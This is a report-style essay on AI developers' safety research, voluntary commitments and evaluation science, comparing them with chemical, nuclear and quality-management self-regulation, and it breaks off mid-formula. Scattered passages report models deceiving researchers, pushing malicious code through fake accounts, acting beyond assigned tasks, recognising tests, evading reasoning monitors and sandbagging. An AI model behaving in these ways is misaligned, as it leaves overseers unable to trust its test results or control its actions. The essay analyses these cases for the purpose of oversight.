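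Anthropic and the institute both investigated what Mythos 5 had done and published their findings together. They agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often recognised a test. A standards committee would draw opposite lessons from the two explanations, and might never have heard of the disagreement if only the developer had investigated.

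A contest would measure skill better than citation counts. A neutral group could train ten models with hidden faults, then give a developer's team and an outside team the same access, computing power and time. The organisers would count the faults each team found and its false alarms. Developers would have a strong claim to lead the research if their teams regularly won, including on models from other companies. If the teams found different faults, the research behind a standard would need both teams.

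### The choice of subjects

Companies have reasons to study some dangers more than others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. Delaney and Guest also considered which approaches each company had an incentive to pursue, because companies might be working on a subject without publishing.

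They thought three subjects were likely to stay neglected: model organisms, harm from AI systems interacting with one another, and "safety by design", such as formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way. The prediction about model organisms now looks wrong, because researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic regularly build them, as in the reward-seeking study. Developers evidently take up a neglected subject once it becomes useful to their own work.

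Strauss and colleagues looked for neglected subjects in a larger set of papers. They used one of OpenAI's models to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into categories. Company research concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while research on bias came mostly from universities. They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to eight areas where AI already causes harm or legal trouble. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched.

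The table gives their counts. The last column shows how many papers the companies would have written if they had given each area the same share of their output as the universities did.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |
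| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Relative to the universities' rate, companies wrote much less about medicine and misinformation, and roughly twice as much about errors, which annoy paying customers. The two groups neglected persuasion and auditing about equally. Most of these numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The data also end in March 2025, before the incidents that dominated 2026.

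AI companies published only seven papers on disclosure, auditing and standards in just over five years. Universities, with more than twice the output, published only 15. By the time governments and developers began to promise checks on AI companies, neither group had studied in much depth how to carry them out.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely but catastrophic dangers ahead of everyday ones. That emphasis is less of a problem for standards on catastrophic risk, which depend on the alignment and testing research that companies favour, but it is a serious problem for a standard on medical advice or on chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. No paper in the sample dealt with addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

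Developers' safety arguments have gaps even on catastrophic risk. METR noticed that Anthropic's February argument about automated research overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before full automation. Cotra, who works at METR, says no company has published safety claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

Counting published papers will never settle whether companies choose their research subjects well, because the count leaves out whatever they study in private. An evaluator with wide access could count a developer's internal projects by subject and publish only the totals. After a few years, researchers could compare those totals with the causes of serious incidents. If most incidents came from areas the developer had barely studied, that developer would be a poor choice to set the research agenda.

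### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models might covertly pursue aims it doesn't share. It argues that severe and pervasive misalignment of this kind, unknown to the company, is very unlikely. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of the report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

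The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't overturn the conclusion that risk was low, but anyone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers relied on the report alone, so they couldn't look for problems Anthropic had left out of both versions.

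Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, and did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after the company commented but kept their conclusions. However, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It accepted harsh criticism but withheld details that might help competitors. Two documents are too few to establish a pattern, but a desire to protect commercial secrets explains Anthropic's choices better than a desire to avoid embarrassment.

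Secrecy for commercial reasons can still mislead readers. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other scientists could have helped most with that evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from automated research were low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have little way to check these judgements.

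Other companies have also become more guarded. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was delaying some strategically important papers by six months. Part of the fall may instead reflect DeepMind's move from pure research to building the Gemini models.

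Cotra argues that secrecy harms the developers' safety work, because their researchers learn about one another's methods mainly from public papers and reports. Legal and social obstacles make it difficult for them to share details privately. The Frontier Model Forum's members have managed to exchange jailbreaks, but a jailbreak reveals much less about how a company builds its models than a training method does. Some findings should still stay secret, such as working instructions for defeating a safeguard.

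A partial remedy is to show an evaluator both the full and the public versions of a document. Anthropic did this in 2025 with an earlier report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The evaluator can then tell the public whether the missing parts matter, even if it can't describe them.

In medicine, researchers can measure what companies leave out of the published record. Drug makers must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval, so the agency's files include trials that never reached a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to trace 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only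 three appeared as failures.

Developers could register safety studies in the same way, stating the question and method before they have results. Without a register, outsiders can't tell whether a company suppressed a study or never ran it. Entries could stay confidential for a year to protect trade secrets. If developers then published unfavourable studies as often as favourable ones, they would have answered the main doubt about letting them publish their own research.

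### Sponsorship bias in medicine

Nobody has measured how much developers' interests affect the results of their safety research. The closest well-measured comparison is again drugs and medical devices, whose manufacturers pay for many studies of their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined the findings of 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with others. Their review appeared in the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of medical evidence.

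Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

These figures show how often studies favoured a product, not how much better they made it look. Sponsored products might also have been more promising to begin with, but that can't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

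Poor technique doesn't explain the difference either. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did at least as well as others on the standard checks for bias. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, pointed to subtler influences, including how a sponsor frames the question and designs the study (University of Sydney, 2017). In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues found that 90 per cent of company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another favoured the sponsor's drug. Sometimes two companies tested the same pair of drugs and each found its own to be better. A sponsor could help its drug by choosing an unsuitable dose of the competitor's.

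AI developers make similar choices, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task. A company can report its method honestly and still have chosen a design that was likely to produce a reassuring result.

There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 1.34 to AI, though. An American AI developer, unlike a drug maker, can sell its product without favourable test results. The direction of the bias is also less certain, because a high score for hacking may alarm regulators but attract customers who want to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anyone can repeat a test on a released model fairly cheaply, while a drug trial can take years. These differences are little help with internal models, which outsiders can test only with the developer's agreement.

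OpenAI took part in the reward-seeking study, which reported that one of the company's own training runs had increased a dangerous tendency. This is some evidence that companies do not always hide bad news. But the study appeared more than a year after OpenAI released o3, and publishing a similar result about a model it was about to sell would be a harder test of its openness.

The medical evidence is most relevant to decisions where a developer gains from a low score, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Companies and outside evaluators may eventually assess enough of the same models to allow a comparison of how often each group called the risk acceptable, which would be an AI equivalent of the Cochrane figure.

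### Leading and supplying

Access is the developers' greatest advantage and also the easiest to share. METR led its early 2026 pilot assessment, and four companies supplied the models. METR says that none of them removed information important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Højmark and colleagues' study was a closer partnership, with OpenAI researchers among its authors.

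Developers will find it harder to contribute money and staff without influencing the research. A developer can pay into a fund that someone else distributes, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do with the AI Safety Fund, though the Forum itself manages that fund. Engineers on loan can explain how a company's systems work, but they will expect to return to their jobs and may hesitate to embarrass colleagues.

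A company that gives outside researchers access to its models still has some control over what they study. If it offers an old model but refuses a new one, it has helped to choose the research question. One way to limit this is for the outside team to write down its question first and then request the material it needs, with the right to publish any refusal. Readers would then know which studies the company had prevented.

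Developers should probably lead work that changes their own systems, such as redesigning a monitoring program or repairing a training method. Waiting for outsiders would slow urgent repairs, and the details may be too sensitive to share. The case for outside leadership is strongest when the research evaluates the developer. If OpenAI built a filter to stop jailbreaks, for example, its engineers would know best how to improve it, but an outside team should design the test of whether it works. OpenAI should supply the filter, the computing power and someone to answer technical questions.

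The main constraint on this division of labour is the number of qualified outsiders. Teams as small as METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI can lead only a few large studies a year, so developers will keep leading most of the rest unless somebody pays to train and employ many more independent researchers.

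## Whether companies keep to voluntary standards

A voluntary standard reduces risk only if companies follow it, including when that costs them money. Several groups have compared AI companies' promises with what the companies publish, and found that companies kept some promises and not others, and that outsiders often can't tell which ones were kept. Older industries have longer records, so economists can compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that didn't.

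### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who reported flaws.

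Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

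The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple came last with 13. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because the text gives Palantir, a data analysis company, no points and the table gives it full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

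The ten companies may have protected their weights without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A score based on public documents therefore depends on what a company discloses as well as what it does. Suppose two companies each make 30 promises. One keeps 24 but publishes evidence for only 12, while the other keeps 15 and publishes evidence for them all. The first would score 40 per cent and the second 50, even though the first kept more promises.

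High scores can also be misleading. The average for watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or images received the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

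The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership itself earned a company one point for sharing information on risks, but this explains only about three percentage points of the gap. Large companies with many policy staff may be more likely both to join the Forum and to publish documents. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of similar companies that hadn't signed the commitments, so they couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did.

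### Who published a framework after Seoul

The promise in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit is much easier to check. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by that summit in February 2025, when the UK government added their names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

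About ten months after the deadline, 60 per cent of the companies had kept their promise to publish a safety framework, or 70 per cent if IBM and Samsung count. The companies that had not published one faced no penalty. Most of the leading developers were among the twelve that had, which matters more for catastrophic risk than the overall percentage does. But publishing a framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments, and the others depend on what the framework contains.

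### Grades for the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded those twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18.

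Some of the gap exists because the benchmark is strict, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied the best passage on each subject from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent. This combined score exceeded the median most in governance, where companies could borrow established practices such as internal audit. Seven of the twelve frameworks didn't provide for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their reports without interference.

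Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of the frameworks, so a company that wrote an excellent policy and ignored it would score higher than one with sound practices it never wrote down. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

The newest broad review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on six subjects, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework two years after the Seoul summit.

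| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they graded | Actions shown in companies' own documents | The text of safety frameworks | Policies, tests, research and conduct |
| Sample | 16 companies, 30 indicators | 12 companies, 65 criteria | 9 companies, 37 indicators |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |
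| Main weakness | Treats silence as failure | Cannot show whether companies follow the text | Experts weigh the indicators as they like |

The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so nobody can reproduce the result. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights.

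The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. This finding doesn't depend on anyone's grades, and anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

### How xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks

xAI's draft framework, published in February 2025, set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on hacking tests. The release had no model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although the framework had committed xAI to sharing evaluation results. The final framework, published in August, dropped the thresholds and changed "would" to "may" in several places. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that xAI might do so.

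Google DeepMind's changes were less dramatic. An earlier version of its framework set a threshold for AI research at a model that could roughly double the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

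Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can have good reasons for such edits. It may have found that a threshold measured the wrong thing, or it may have kept a stricter rule internally. But neither company gave a clear justification, so readers can't tell whether the edits fixed a mistake or weakened a commitment. If every company measures its risk against its competitors', one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

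### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic explained its changes at much greater length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had probably been the strongest example of a voluntary standard making an AI company do something expensive. In May 2025 the company activated its level 3 safeguards for some models. Anthropic said it had developed increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons because the policy required them. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway.

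On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed the pledge to pause. It said it did this because governments had moved more slowly than it expected and it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). It also thought that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, citing RAND's finding that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

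Competition was Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

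The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the level 3 safeguards as a firm commitment, but protection against theft by most state-backed attackers is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In return, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions to the policy by the end of May.

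Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, though they began with a rather negative view. They point to a footnote in the old policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency. The pledge was therefore always conditional, but many people read it as firm and Anthropic didn't correct them.

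Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding transparency.

Anthropic says it made the change before it reached the levels where the hardest requirements would have applied. If so, it never refused a required pause. But the company followed the standard while the requirements were manageable and rewrote it when it expected them to become too burdensome. Anyone who had relied on the pledge for protection against the most dangerous models would have lost that protection just before those models arrived.

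### A shelved model and a delayed one

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

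In this case a standard appears to have constrained OpenAI, which gave up a planned product. But OpenAI had set the standard itself, and its leaders can make safety decisions without the group that advises them on safety. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the product, because customers don't want a model that lies to them or uses their applications without permission. Its loss was limited, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a dangerous model that customers liked, at a time when OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

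Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the postponement. No published threshold required it, and nine months earlier Anthropic had removed the pledge most likely to have required a delay.

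The delay is evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, even after arguing that unilateral commitments make little sense. But nobody outside Anthropic could have insisted on the delay, and Anthropic can end it at any time. It also does not oblige competitors to wait.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. No company offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that all these statements depended on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms each could verify.

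### Responsible Care

The chemical industry faced a similar problem. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that members had to accept. It didn't require outside inspection, and in the programme's first decade the association didn't expel anyone for breaking the codes.

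Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known study of the programme in 2000. They used the government's records of toxic emissions from thousands of chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business, so they could compare members with non-members without penalising companies that made dirtier products.

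Companies with worse records than others in their sector were more likely to be members. This alone needn't count against the programme, since those companies had the most to improve, but members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work, because nobody would punish them.

Members and non-members may have differed in ways the emissions records didn't capture. In a 2013 study of about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but shouldn't have directly affected a plant's pollution. They found that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

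By contrast, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by roughly three per 100 plants each year, a fall of more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A code may help managers do something already in their company's interest but fail to make them protect other people.

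From the mid-2000s, the association required its members to obtain outside certification. These studies cover only earlier years, so their results apply to a programme in which companies largely checked their own compliance, as most AI developers did when they made their first commitments.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined.

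INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Teams of permanent staff and experienced engineers from other operators watch the control room, interview workers and examine maintenance. INPO then rates the plant from one to five. It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives have heard the ratings of one another's plants at an annual meeting.

Several outside pressures support the inspections. The industry's mutual insurer has required INPO membership for coverage and considered ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant down. The Price-Anderson Act also requires operators to help pay for a serious accident at any company's plant, currently up to about $160 million for each reactor they own.

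The operators also feared that another meltdown would turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, referred to this shared risk in the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, criticism from peers changed the company only after the federal regulator had acted. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a severe letter about its management, and the chairman and the president soon left.

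Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a nuclear plant, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members.

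INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid almost to its thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage. Kierans and colleagues report that some researchers think Japan's nuclear industry, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, complied with formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

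### Certificates and self-selection

Self-selection can bias studies of certified standards. If careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, certified companies will look safer even if the standard changes nothing.

In a 2010 study, David Levine and Michael Toffel followed nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and wages.

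The results for safety were much weaker. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted the standard, but the total cost of injuries didn't. This is less surprising given that ISO 9001 is meant to give customers a consistent product and includes little about protecting workers. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, so better managers may still explain some of the adopters' success.

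ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has the same basic structure and also relies on auditors the company hires. The Californian evidence suggests that such a standard can change how a company runs and perhaps bring it more business. It is much weaker evidence that the standard would reduce the kinds of accidents customers don't notice.

Another 2010 study, by Jodi Short and Toffel, examined when companies keep promises to police themselves. It covered American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had made such a promise to the government. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with bad records were the least likely to follow through.

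### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Companies complied best where outsiders inspected them, every dangerous operator took part, and weak performers faced a penalty they couldn't escape by leaving the program. It also helped when one company's accident could hurt the others, but that wasn't enough by itself. After Bhopal, chemical companies had good reason to fear another disaster at a competitor's plant, yet many members of Responsible Care still left the work to others.

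| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required | Regular, with engineers from other operators | Beginning, mostly on terms agreed with developers |
| Participation | Members of one trade association | Every US nuclear operator | Varies; some developers have joined almost nothing |
| Penalties | Expulsion, which the association didn't use | Higher premiums, pressure on executives, closure by the regulator | Fines in the EU and some states; no general federal power to block a release |
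| Shared exposure | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation, and a shared bill | Damage to reputation, and sudden government restrictions |
| Competition for customers | Strong | Weak at first | Very strong |

Inspection of AI developers has improved most, now that METR works inside Anthropic and the companies in the White House Accord are due to appoint outside auditors. But a developer can still negotiate what its evaluators see. In the US nuclear industry, by contrast, INPO inspects every operator by a common method, and an operator that refused would have trouble with its insurer.

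The European Commission and California can now penalise developers. The US government has restricted models in an emergency, but too unpredictably to give developers much reason to follow any particular standard.

Government restrictions on one developer can affect others. After the government froze Anthropic's strongest models in June, OpenAI had to limit the release of its own new model. A serious accident at one company would probably lead to restrictions on all of them.

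Competition is the biggest difference between the AI and nuclear industries. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, and state regulators usually let them recover safety costs through their prices. They could show a neighbouring company their maintenance records without losing customers to it. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and a company that pauses may lose sales and researchers.

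On this evidence, developers will probably keep promises that are visible, easy to keep and useful to their business, such as publishing a framework or hiring an auditor. They may also hold back a bad model for a few weeks or months. A promise to stop for a long time while competitors continue deserves much less trust, and Anthropic has said publicly that it would not make sense to keep such a promise.

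A law could change some of these incentives without setting a technical standard. For example, it could require every frontier developer to pay $5 billion towards the damage if any one of them caused a catastrophe, much as nuclear operators share the bill for an accident. Each developer would then have a direct financial reason to want its competitors' laboratories inspected. At present, a developer whose competitor has an accident might face new restrictions, but it might also gain the competitor's customers.

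## Whether the science is firm enough to standardise

An inspector with access to a developer's laboratory still needs something to measure. Two inspectors applying the 1915 boiler code to the same boiler would normally agree, but frontier AI has no standard that dependable. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Tests become too easy as models improve, and laboratories often report results without stating the uncertainty.

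A test needs four properties before a standard can rest on it:

- Validity: the score reflects the ability or behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.
- Reproducibility: different laboratories testing the same model get the same result, within a known margin.
- Stated uncertainty: the laboratory reports a range as well as a score.
- A justified limit: someone can explain why the pass mark is where it is.

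### What the score measures

A hacking test is meant to show whether a model could break into a real network, but a high score may only mean that the model has seen the answers, because developers train their models on much of the internet, including published test questions. To avoid this problem, NIST launched a programme in July that grades models on data it keeps private, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, so it will not help with hacking or biology for now.

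Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results, where AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between good models and better ones. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. It rated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the most it could measure without writing new tasks.

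Saturation matters less for a safety limit than for a ranking. If a model completes 49 of 50 dangerous tasks and the limit is 15, the developer doesn't need a finer measurement to know that the model has exceeded it. But the developer also has to decide how strong the model's safeguards should be, and can't tell from the test whether the next model needs stronger ones.

### Models that recognise a test

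Unlike a boiler, a language model may behave differently when it is being inspected. In the system card, or safety document, that it published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising an evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together, these findings are more worrying than either alone, because evaluators usually look for signs of this awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a model keeps those signs out of its reasoning, it may recognise a test without anyone knowing.

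Suppose a model recognises 60 per cent of tests and never breaks a given rule in those. It breaks the rule in 5 per cent of the rest, so evaluators measure a rate of 2 per cent across all tests. If the model treats only 10 per cent of its ordinary work as a test, it breaks the rule in 4.5 per cent of that work overall, more than twice the measured rate.

This problem affects tests of ability less than tests of conduct. A model can't gain the skill to break into a network by noticing that someone is testing it, so a high score is still good evidence of danger. A low score is weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have failed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

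Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by interfering with the model's internal workings. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent being in a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. Such methods require access to the model's weights, and researchers can't be sure they have found all the relevant activity. Until they can, two competent laboratories may keep disagreeing about what an improved score means, as Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute did over Anthropic's newer models.

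### Whether two laboratories agree

A laboratory can change a model's score considerably without changing the model. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had solved 2.7 per cent of the problems in one software engineering test with an early supporting program and 28.3 per cent with a later one. Under a standard with a limit of 10 per cent, the same model would have passed or failed depending on which program the laboratory used.

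Government institutes have begun to agree on methods. In July their international network, NAAIMES (2026), published shared practices for automated evaluations, including ways of drawing out a model's full ability. The document doesn't cover how to interpret the results, tests that attack a model's safeguards, or tests in which a model uses tools over many steps, though it refers evaluators to other guidance on the last of these. The institutes have therefore made most progress on the simplest kind of test, while many of the worst dangers involve a model acting for hours with tools.

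Secrecy also makes agreement harder. Anthropic's February argument about automated research relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the company's own collections of tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR could examine some of it, but most other laboratories could not repeat the tests. Publishing every question would solve that problem but would also let developers train on the answers. It might be better for several independent laboratories to hold the same secret questions and publish the procedure, so that they could check one another's results without revealing the questions.

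### Twelve tasks out of fifty

Suppose a standard allows a laboratory to release a model only if it can complete no more than 30 per cent of hacking tasks of a certain kind. The laboratory tests a model on 50 of these tasks and it completes 12, or 24 per cent, so it seems to meet the limit comfortably.

But the 50 tasks are only a sample of those the laboratory might have set, and a different 50 would probably have given a different score. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95 per cent of such ranges would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula is a good choice for a small sample:

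interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

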